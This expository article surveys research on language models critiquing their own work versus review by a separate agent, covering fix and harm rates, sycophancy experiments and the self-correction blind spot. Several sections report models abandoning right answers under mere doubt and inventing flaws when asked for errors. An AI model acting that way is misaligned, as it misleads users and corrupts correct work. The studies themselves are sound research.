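# Self-Critique by the Authoring Model Versus Attack by a Separate Agent

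## Two ways to have a model's work attacked

Self-critique and attack by a separate agent are two ways of using a language model to find mistakes in a language model's work. In self-critique, the model instance that produced the work, called the author, looks for flaws in it within the same conversation. In an attack by a separate agent, an attacker receives the work with instructions to find its flaws. The attacker can be a different model or another instance of the same model in its own conversation. Both methods are common in programming. A user can send one more message asking the model to check what it has just written, and Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to have a separate reviewer check a change before treating a task as done.

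The main reason to use a separate agent is that models often fail to correct their own answers when a user merely asks them to reconsider. But a separate agent requires at least one more model call, and models share many of their errors. Only experiments can show whether separation helps and, if so, which part of it helps.

### One bug, two conversations

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that counts the working days from one date to another, both dates included. The model replies with this:

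```python
from datetime import timedelta

def working_days(start, end):
    count = 0
    day = start
    while day < end:
        if day.weekday() < 5:
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

The loop stops a day early, so the function returns 4 instead of 5 for a Monday to the Friday of the same week. The comparison in the `while` line should be `<=`. The bug is easy to miss because the function still gives the right count for any range that ends on a Saturday or Sunday.

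The user can now type "Find the errors in this function" in the same conversation, or paste the function into a new conversation under the same instruction. The function and instruction are the same in both cases, and the model may be too, but the rest of the model's input is different.

### What the model receives

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library for running open models, explains that all such models, whether or not they are trained for chat, continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Software converts the list of messages into that sequence and usually inserts special tokens that mark each message, or turn, with a role. The common roles are user, assistant (the model) and system (standing instructions).

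The model also retains nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, so the developer's program sends the whole history every time unless it uses a trial feature that stores the conversation for a few minutes. When the user asks for errors in the second message, the model receives the original request, the function in a turn labeled as the assistant's, and the new instruction. In the new conversation, it receives only the instruction and the function, both in a user turn.

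The interface also accepts assistant turns that the model didn't write. A developer can put someone else's function in an assistant turn, or put the model's own function in a user turn. In the input, only the turn that contains the text indicates who wrote it, so experimenters can change the apparent author without changing the text.

A "separate agent" may therefore be the same weights (the numbers set in training) with a different input. In Claude Code, a session can hand work to subagents, which run in their own contexts. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says a custom subagent gets its own system prompt, its own tool permissions and "optionally its own model". If the user skips that option, the work is attacked by the same model that wrote it, running in a separate context.

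The word "self" is also ambiguous. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defined critique as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", and self-critique as a model's assessment of its own outputs. It illustrates self-critique with a model judging its own earlier answer in a separate prompt that opens with worked examples. That example counts as a fresh session under the narrower meaning used above, where the author looks for flaws inside the conversation that produced the work.

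### Degrees of separation

There are several stops between rereading one's own half-finished reply and calling in another company's model.

| Degree | What the reviewer reads | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | The request and the reply so far | The model rechecks the loop before it ends its message |
| Later turn of the same conversation | The full history, then an instruction to find flaws | "Find the errors" as the next message |
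| Fresh session with the original request | The request, the work and the instruction | A new conversation with the user's request and the function |
| Fresh session with the work alone | The work and the instruction | A new conversation with the function only |
| Different model | The work, with or without the request | Either kind of new conversation, with other weights |

A reviewer that doesn't see the user's request can miss bugs that depend on it. For example, a function that leaves out the end date is reasonable on its own, and Python's ranges work the same way. Only the request makes it a bug, so a reviewer with just the code might describe the behaviour correctly and still pass it. One argument for withholding the request is that a reviewer that can't check the work against stated requirements has to judge it on its merits, and may notice contradictions or gaps that the requirements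 never mentioned.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives a procedure for the version in which the reviewer sees only the work. The user finishes the work in one session, extracts the final text, and discards the conversation. A new session receives that text and a prompt with five checks: factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the real environment, possible misreadings, and missing content. The user then applies the findings to the work. Nobody tells the new session that the same model wrote the text. Anthropic's recommended review step separates the reviewer from the author slightly less, since the subagent sees the changed code and any criteria the user supplies, but not the reasoning behind the change.

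Moving from one row of the table to the next often changes several things at once. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, is unusually explicit about this for an experiment that covers every row except the same turn. Moving the review from a later turn to a fresh session that contains only the work removes both the history and the request. Moving from there to a different model that sees the request changes the model and restores the request. The reviewers also ran under different system instructions, because some worked through Claude Code, some through OpenAI's coding agent Codex and some through a bare interface to Google's Gemini. The Codex reviewer could read files in its working directory, and no record shows which directory that was. The models also differ in ability. Song concludes that none of the comparisons isolates the effect of using an independent model.

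There are five things to check in any claim that separation helped: history, information about the task, instructions, tools and ability. An experiment that changes three of them at once can still help a user choose between setups, but it cannot show why the better one works.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

To attack the working-days function successfully, a reviewer has to detect that something is wrong, and someone then has to locate the fault in the `while` line and repair it. A reviewer can manage only part of this. For example, one that notices the wrong Monday-to-Friday result might propose adding 1 to the returned count, which fixes every range that ends on a working day but breaks every range that ends on a weekend.

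*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection, location and correction separately on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Detection meant labelling a wrong solution as wrong, location meant naming the first bad step, and correction meant reaching the right answer. The models are old and weak by current standards, but their detection rates differed widely while their correction rates were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 and corrected 43.

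A model can correct more errors than it detects because Li's correction prompt had it rework every wrong solution, whether or not it had flagged the solution as wrong. A model that solves a problem again will sometimes get it right without finding the old mistake. The prompts also differed in wording, with the detection prompt referring to "this solution" and the correction prompt to "your previous solution". The detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% may therefore reflect skill at detecting errors or a tendency to call solutions wrong.

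When Li added the model's own guess at the faulty step to the prompt, corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude. DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li writes that such hints hurt every model. A bad guess probably makes the model focus on the wrong part of the solution.

A reviewer of longer work returns a list of objections, and researchers score such lists with three numbers. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

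If a program has five flaws, a reviewer that raises eight objections, two of them sound, has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.31. A reviewer that raises one sound objection and stops has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. The F1 scores are almost the same, but the first reviewer leaves the author six false objections to deal with and the second leaves none. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and F1 alone does not show how many of a reviewer's objections are false.

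All three numbers depend on someone's list of the real flaws. In both of Song's experiments, the list contains only errors inserted on purpose, so reporting any other genuine bug lowers a reviewer's precision.

### The accounting of a second pass

An objection doesn't change an answer until someone acts on it. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) therefore excludes pure verdicts from its accounting. A judge that only labels an answer right or wrong has its own error rates, but it leaves the answer unchanged.

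Once somebody revises, two kinds of change affect accuracy. Let *a* be the initial accuracy. Let *f* be the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that the second pass makes right, and *h* the harm rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Wrong answers are 1 − *a* of the total, so the pass gains (1 − *a*)*f* and loses *ah*:

new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ah*

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) derived an equivalent formula that uses the share of right answers that stay right instead of the harm rate. Reitich points out that the formula is an accounting identity, not a theory of how models behave. It holds exactly for any set of answers, provided the same rule marks them right or wrong before and after revision.

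In a set of 100 answers with *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, the second pass fixes 6 of the 20 wrong answers regardless of *h*. If *h* = 0.05, it also breaks 4 of the 80 right ones, and accuracy rises to 0.82. If *h* = 0.10, it breaks 8, and accuracy falls to 0.78.

Detection and repair fit into the same formula when only flagged answers go to revision. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) writes the fix rate, *f*, as the share of wrong answers flagged times the share of those that revision repairs, and the harm rate, *h*, as the share of right answers flagged times the share of those that revision damages. A reviewer that flags 60% of wrong answers, half of which the author then repairs, gives the *f* of 0.3 above. If it also flags 20% of right answers, *h* is 0.10 when the author damages half of them and 0.05 when the author damages a quarter. A false objection therefore does harm only if the author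 changes a right answer to a wrong one in response. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses the same split and adds that when the model never learned the fact in question, flagging the error achieves almost nothing unless the reviewer also supplies the right value.

The break-even point is where gains equal losses. Setting (1 − *a*)*f* = *ah* gives

*h* = *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*

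The more accurate the author, the lower the critic's harm rate must be for the critique to help. With *f* = 0.3, the harm rate must be below 0.075 for an author with an accuracy of 0.8. For an author at 0.95, it must be below about 0.016, or about one and a half broken answers in every hundred right ones. In Reitich's ratio form, the fix rate must exceed three times the harm rate at an accuracy of 0.75, and nineteen times at 0.95. If the harm rate is above 1/19, a critic lowers the accuracy of the author at 0.95 even if it fixes every error.

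Whether self-revision helps depends heavily on how many of the first answers were right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without outside information. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B began with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270. Revision fixed 122 wrong answers (a fix rate of 35%) and broke 159 right ones (a harm rate of 5.4%). The break-even harm rate was 4.2%, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same fix rate and a harm rate of 19.1%, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 230 of its 1,319 first answers were right.

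Some of that gain probably comes from fixing how answers were presented rather than their arithmetic. Yang and colleagues measured 71% on GSM8K for the older Llama-3-8B before any revision, against 17% here, so many of the first answers may have failed on format or length. *The Calibration Floor* separates format repairs from content repairs for this reason.

The two rates are not fixed properties of a model, either. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again while it could see a worked solution to each from another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

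## What happens when the author criticises its own answer

### The first loops

Early results on self-critique were encouraging. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improve their own work on seven tasks, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points without any further training. Their method runs as a loop:

1. The model receives the task and writes a first version.
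2. The same model receives the task and the latest version, and writes feedback.
3. The model receives the task with every version and all the feedback so far, and writes a new version.

The last two steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal, for up to four rounds. Worked examples in the prompts steer the model towards identifying a specific passage and proposing a concrete change. For example, the feedback on a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

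The gains varied widely between tasks. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its first versions 25.4%. On grade-school maths, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it objected to at most about a quarter of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

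*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a separate evaluation step to the loop. The model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, then tries again with its reflections in the prompt. With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of the Python programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% in a single attempt.

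In most of these experiments, the evaluator had information that the authoring model lacked. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each attempt with the known answer. In a text-based household game, the most successful evaluator was a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection when the model kept repeating an action without effect or took more than 30 actions. On programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests itself, but the system ran them, so the results were external feedback.

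Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests to measure reflection alone. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 30 at the first attempt, 34 with tests and reflection, and 26 with reflection but no tests. Without a passing test to stop it, the model kept editing programs that already worked, though a difference of four problems either way is small. Poor tests were also a problem. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, against 1% on HumanEval, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77% with reflection.

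### Taking the right answer away

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain from self-correction remained when the model revised its answer with no new information from tests, tools, people or other models. They called this setting intrinsic self-correction.

The procedure used three user messages in one conversation. The first posed a question, the second was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the third asked the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. The model could review and improve its answer twice. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA. HotpotQA had its own prompt, and the models answered its questions from memory.

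Huang and colleagues tested self-critique in two ways. In the first, as in earlier work, a program compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped the revisions as soon as they matched. In the second, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After correction that stops at the right answer | After two rounds without that signal |
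|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If revision stops once an answer is right, the harm rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. This rule also rewards guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong first answers with a random pick from the remaining options would reach 87.9% after two tries, close to the 89.7% the model reached by revising its own answers.

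Without the signal, every model lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 did worst on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options there often look relevant and being asked to review its answer pushes the model towards one of them. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less. Under one of three wordings, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a point, which is one question in a sample of 200. The result for that model is closer to no effect than to harm, but GPT-4's loss of 6.5 points on the same test is harder to attribute to chance.

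Some of the earlier gains came from weak first prompts instead. One Self-Refine task is to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67% over the loop. Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt and got 82% from GPT-3.5 Turbo in a single call. Adding the correction loop lowered coverage to 75%.

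### Finding an error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues attributed the losses to the models' inability to tell whether their own reasoning was right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by separating the task of finding a mistake from the task of correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Annotators without special expertise marked the first wrong step in four of the five sets, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked most of the fifth.

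Five models then had to name that step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%. PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, reached 24.7% at most. Prompts that made the models check every step separately caught more mistakes, but also made the models report mistakes more often in solutions that had none.

PaLM 2 received its solution up to the step before the marked mistake, wrote a different next step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. The mistake's location was enough for these corrections, since nobody told the model what was wrong with the old step.

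This also helps explain why, in Li's study, a model corrected fewer answers when the prompt included its own guess at the faulty step. Pointing a model to the wrong step can make its answers worse. Tyen and colleagues simulated error locators of varying accuracy. On most puzzles, a locator had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers repaired exceeded the share of right answers broken. None of the five models was that accurate overall.

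Even knowing exactly where a mistake is doesn't guarantee that the author's accuracy will improve. On the object-swapping puzzles, restarting from the marked step fixed 44% of wrong answers and broke 7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that these rates would raise an author's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The 7% figure is rough because it is based on only 45 solutions with right answers.

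Madaan and colleagues had already attributed most of Self-Refine's failures in maths and code to bad feedback. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed a bad fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model received good feedback but applied it badly.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work published up to May 2024 and reached the same conclusion. It found no study in which a model improved its own answers on general tasks, under fair conditions, using feedback from a model that had only been prompted to give it. Conditions were fair if the revision didn't use known answers and the first answer was already the best the model could give with the information available to the critic. Reflexion's HotpotQA result fails the first condition. Self-Refine fails the second, partly because some of its prompts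 for the first answer contained worked examples with the wrong labels.

According to the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, self-correction worked when a tool supplied reliable feedback or when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale. The survey also allowed exceptions for tasks that are unusually easy to check. For example, the model can check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic.

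### Pressure without information

Users often express doubt about an answer without asking the model to check it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of doubt alone in the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer in the same conversation, whether it was right or wrong, without adding any facts about the question. Across seven tasks, the ten models tested changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

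The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. After "Are you sure?", the models changed 27% of their answers and lost 8 points. When the user added "I don't think so" before the same question, they changed 57% and lost 23 points. They lost about as many when the user claimed that their teacher had called the answer wrong. Over all the challenges, GPT-4 lost 6 points and Claude 1.3 lost 35.

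When challenged with "I don't think so, are you sure?", the models abandoned 69% of their wrong answers and 54% of their right ones, so they could partly distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy still fell, because most first answers were right, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can change into another wrong one.

Asking for flaws carries the same risk. "Find the errors in this function" presupposes that there are errors, but there may be none. A model that tends to go along with users can then satisfy the request by making one up, and if the user asks for a fix, the model will change working code. The instruction to "find problems" in Huang and colleagues' experiments also presupposes flaws. That can't fully explain their results, because Llama 2 lost 27.5 points on CommonSenseQA when told to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

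Zhang isolated the effect of the instruction by having eleven models answer BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, then revise the same first answers under five different instructions. Some pushed the model to keep its answer, and others pushed it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral instruction to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Under stronger pressure to switch, the number of right answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. A model told to criticise its own answer harshly may therefore do worse than one told to check it carefully, at least when its first answers are mostly right.

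### Results from 2026

The newer evidence is more mixed than the title of Huang and colleagues' paper suggests. Zhang's main experiment covers 82 combinations of a model and a test. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether statements about correlations support a causal claim.

Average results can conceal losses. Llama-3.1-8B made a large overall gain on GSM8K, but 44 of its right answers became wrong. On Corr2Cause, one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rose from 56% to 84%, while another, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fell from 82% to 40%. Revision can also help a model on one test and hurt it on another, so a user can't learn from one task whether to request revision on a different one.

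One response is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, using the classifier left accuracy at 56%, eliminating the whole gain from revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was evaluated on new questions.

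*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on tasks chosen because a second look could plausibly help. When results were pooled across models, self-correction improved the score on every test. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems (SAT), in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 79% to 93%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

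The study's transition figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that one model can behave differently across tasks. The rates below are calculated from those figures. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fix rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
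| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On SAT, the model kept all its right answers. On HLE, it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, but still ended with more right answers than it started with because it corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones. This improvement is weak evidence about self-critique, because many of the original 22 right answers may have been lucky guesses that revision replaced with other guesses.

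The word games gave a weaker version of the SAT result. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Stav and colleagues let the model reconsider its clue before the partner saw it. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 1.89 to 2.07 words per turn on their scale, and the model usually kept its first clue. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Across the three word games, 13 of the 15 results improved, but only five of the gains were statistically significant for the individual model.

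### Why some tasks favour self-critique

Self-critique is most likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it and the prompt already contains everything needed for the check. SAT is close to an ideal case. Suppose the conditions are "A or not B", "B or C", and "not A or not C", and the model proposes A true, B false, C true. Checking each condition shows that the third fails and which variables are involved. Changing A to false satisfies all three. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

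Such a check protects right answers as well as exposing wrong ones. If every condition holds, the model has a reason to stop, as it did when a test passed in Reflexion. That probably explains why no model in the study by Stav and colleagues changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all SAT problems.

A maths word problem gives the model less to check its answer against. It can check the arithmetic of each step, but if it misread the question, checking mostly means solving the problem again. If the second solution differs from the first, the model can't tell from the prompt which is right. Factual questions can be even harder to check, because a model that lacks a fact when it answers will rarely have it when it reviews the answer.

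The working-days function is an intermediate case. A model that only rereads the loop may well approve it again. The request contains enough information to test the function, but the model has to initiate the test. If it traces the variables through the loop for a case such as Monday to Friday, it will get 4, where the request requires 5.

Variation within BBEH fits this account, though not perfectly. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each of its 23 tasks for how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning they require. Average gains rose with both ratings (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.54). Self-correction raised scores by 13 points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered them by 4 points on movie recommendations. But the largest gain, 16 points, came on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and the raters had scored these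 below average for ease of verification. A long chain of reasoning has more steps that can go wrong, so a second attempt can help even when the answer isn't easy to check.

Self-critique may help in a different way in word games. Codenames has no single right clue, so the model doesn't have to detect an error, only compare its first idea with some alternatives and pick the best. This fails when the model nearly always picks its second idea, as Claude Haiku 4.5 does, because it is then replacing the first idea without comparing the two.

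Differences between the prompts may inflate the gains on checkable tasks. For SAT, the second-pass prompt spells out a clause-by-clause procedure, while the first prompt only asks the model to analyse the formula and give a satisfying assignment. Stav and colleagues took care not to add new requirements, but including the same procedure in the first prompt might have captured part of the gain. Stronger models also have less to gain from an extra pass. Gemini 3 Pro improved only modestly on BBEH, perhaps partly because it already corrects itself while reasoning towards its first answer.

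A model can improve its answer without recognising what was wrong with it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested small models that revised their answers under instructions to avoid stereotypes or toxic language. Mistral-7B's score on questions involving stereotypes about age rose from 59% to 87%. But when Mistral-7B was shown two of its own responses from a detoxification run, it identified the less toxic one less often than its revisions had succeeded. The instruction to avoid toxic language had changed what the model wrote without giving it a reliable way to judge the result. Adding such an instruction to the first prompt might have much the same effect.

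### The missing comparison

None of these failures is evidence that a separate agent would have done better. An author may be unable to tell whether its solution to a maths problem is right because it wrote the solution, or because the problem is hard to check. A reviewer with the same abilities and information would face the second difficulty too. In the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, GPT-4 found the first mistake in PaLM 2's solutions only about half the time, even though it had not written them.

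Many "self-correction" experiments took the answer out of the conversation that produced it before asking the model to critique it. In Self-Refine, the feedback step receives the task and the latest version in a new prompt. Zhang built a prompt from the question, the previous answer and an instruction. On SAT, Stav and colleagues labelled the draft a "PROPOSED SOLUTION" and addressed the model as a strict, sceptical verifier. In these setups, the critic often shares little with the author beyond the model's weights, so they are closer to a fresh session with the original request than to an author reviewing its own earlier turn.

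Liu and colleagues compared self-correction with feedback from another model. On all 12 of their bias and toxicity tests, Mistral-7B did better with feedback from DeepSeek's chat model than when told to correct itself. But DeepSeek's model is far more capable than Mistral-7B, which alone might explain the difference.

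## Why a model misses in its own turn an error it catches in a user's

To test whether authorship itself makes an error harder to catch, an experimenter must keep the model and the work the same and change only where the work appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is a set of problems in which each error appears once as the model's words and once as the user's.

### The same error in two places

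One item uses the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" In the internal condition, the user asks the question, and the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply: "The answer is 3." The model continues from there, and in Tsui's example it ends its turn without adding anything. In the external condition, the user's message contains the question and "The answer is 3." The model starts a new reply, objects that the answer is 2 and explains addition at some length. Neither version includes an instruction to look for errors.

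The benchmark has three parts. The first has 286 trivial questions like this one. The second has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and the third has 448 solutions to harder maths problems with mistakes that a language model made by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the tested model reached the right answer.

Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

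blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn and 20 of the same 100 in its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, meaning that in its own turn the model misses three quarters of the errors it can correct. Dividing by the score on the user's errors separates lack of knowledge from other causes of failure, because a model that corrects an error in a user's message can't have missed the same error in its own turn for lack of knowledge.

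A model with a lower blind-spot ratio can still miss more errors that it could have corrected. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the harder maths errors in the user's turn and 2.0% in its own, a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn and 42.7% in its own, which is a smaller blind spot, at 57%, but a much larger drop in corrections.

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning at length first. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy, including in a third condition where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

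| Errors | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Planted in GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4%. The effect also appears outside maths. Four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-swapping puzzles that Tyen and colleagues had collected. Most closed models don't let a developer write the start of a reply, but Tsui tested two that did. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

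The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. When the error is in its own turn, the model is in the middle of a message and only has to continue, whereas an error in the user's turn requires it to start a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, and therefore makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship. The own-turn condition is also closer to a model rechecking a reply before finishing it than to the usual form of self-critique, in which a user sends a new message asking for errors.

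### Getting the model to check

The "Wait" result suggests that the models could find most of these errors but did not look for them. "Wait" adds no information about the problem, yet it cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on the planted GSM8K errors from 18.3% to about 60%.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, however, so Tsui's figures show how often "Wait" leads a model to fix a wrong answer but not how often it would lead one to abandon a right answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, "Are you sure?" made models abandon many right answers along with the wrong ones. Tsui's figures therefore can't show whether adding "Wait" to every reply would be a good idea.

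Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no words like "Wait", "However" or "Hmm" that might mark a change of mind. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words per example. Polished replies rarely include a mistake followed by its correction, so a model trained on them is unlikely to produce that kind of correction.

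To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces of the second kind, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than maths, yet the model's recovery from planted GSM8K errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. Part of the 76.0% drop arose because the model's accuracy on the same errors in a user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also lowers the blind spot when it is measured as a ratio.

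Models trained to reason at length have a small blind spot, and a few do slightly better on errors in their own turn than on errors in a user's. Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current models that reason before they answer.

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each GSM8K error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences. Tsui calls the result the conversational-role direction.

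The next step was to subtract a multiple of that direction at one layer while the model processed an error in its own turn. This pushes the activations towards the state they have when the error comes from a user, without changing the text. At a multiple of three, Llama's accuracy on the planted GSM8K errors rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. An equally large push in a random direction had almost no effect. Subtracting the direction also improved accuracy on the other two parts of the benchmark, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where there was little room to improve. At a multiple of five, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting itself, as if its earlier words were a user's message.

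This is good evidence that role affects correction in these two models, but it doesn't explain the whole blind spot. At a multiple of three, Llama was still far below the 65.2% it reached when the error really was in the user's turn. "Wait" barely moved the activations along the role direction, so it must work mainly through some other mechanism.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026), Petrova and Vejsiu propose a mathematical explanation. They model an error as a small disturbance in the activations and multiply together the effects of each generation step on it, which gives a matrix. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when the matrix's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is at least 1, because the disturbance then does not die away. They also argue that a word like "Wait" works when its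 relative effect on the activations exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

These two claims are inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu say the threshold has no meaning when ρ is 1 or more, yet they place the blind spot in that range. They reproduce the "Wait" result by setting ρ to 0.95, but they report values of 1.08 to 1.42 for the text models that have the blind spot. Their theory also treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance in its activations, whereas Tsui supplied both as text.

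### The mistakes models make by themselves

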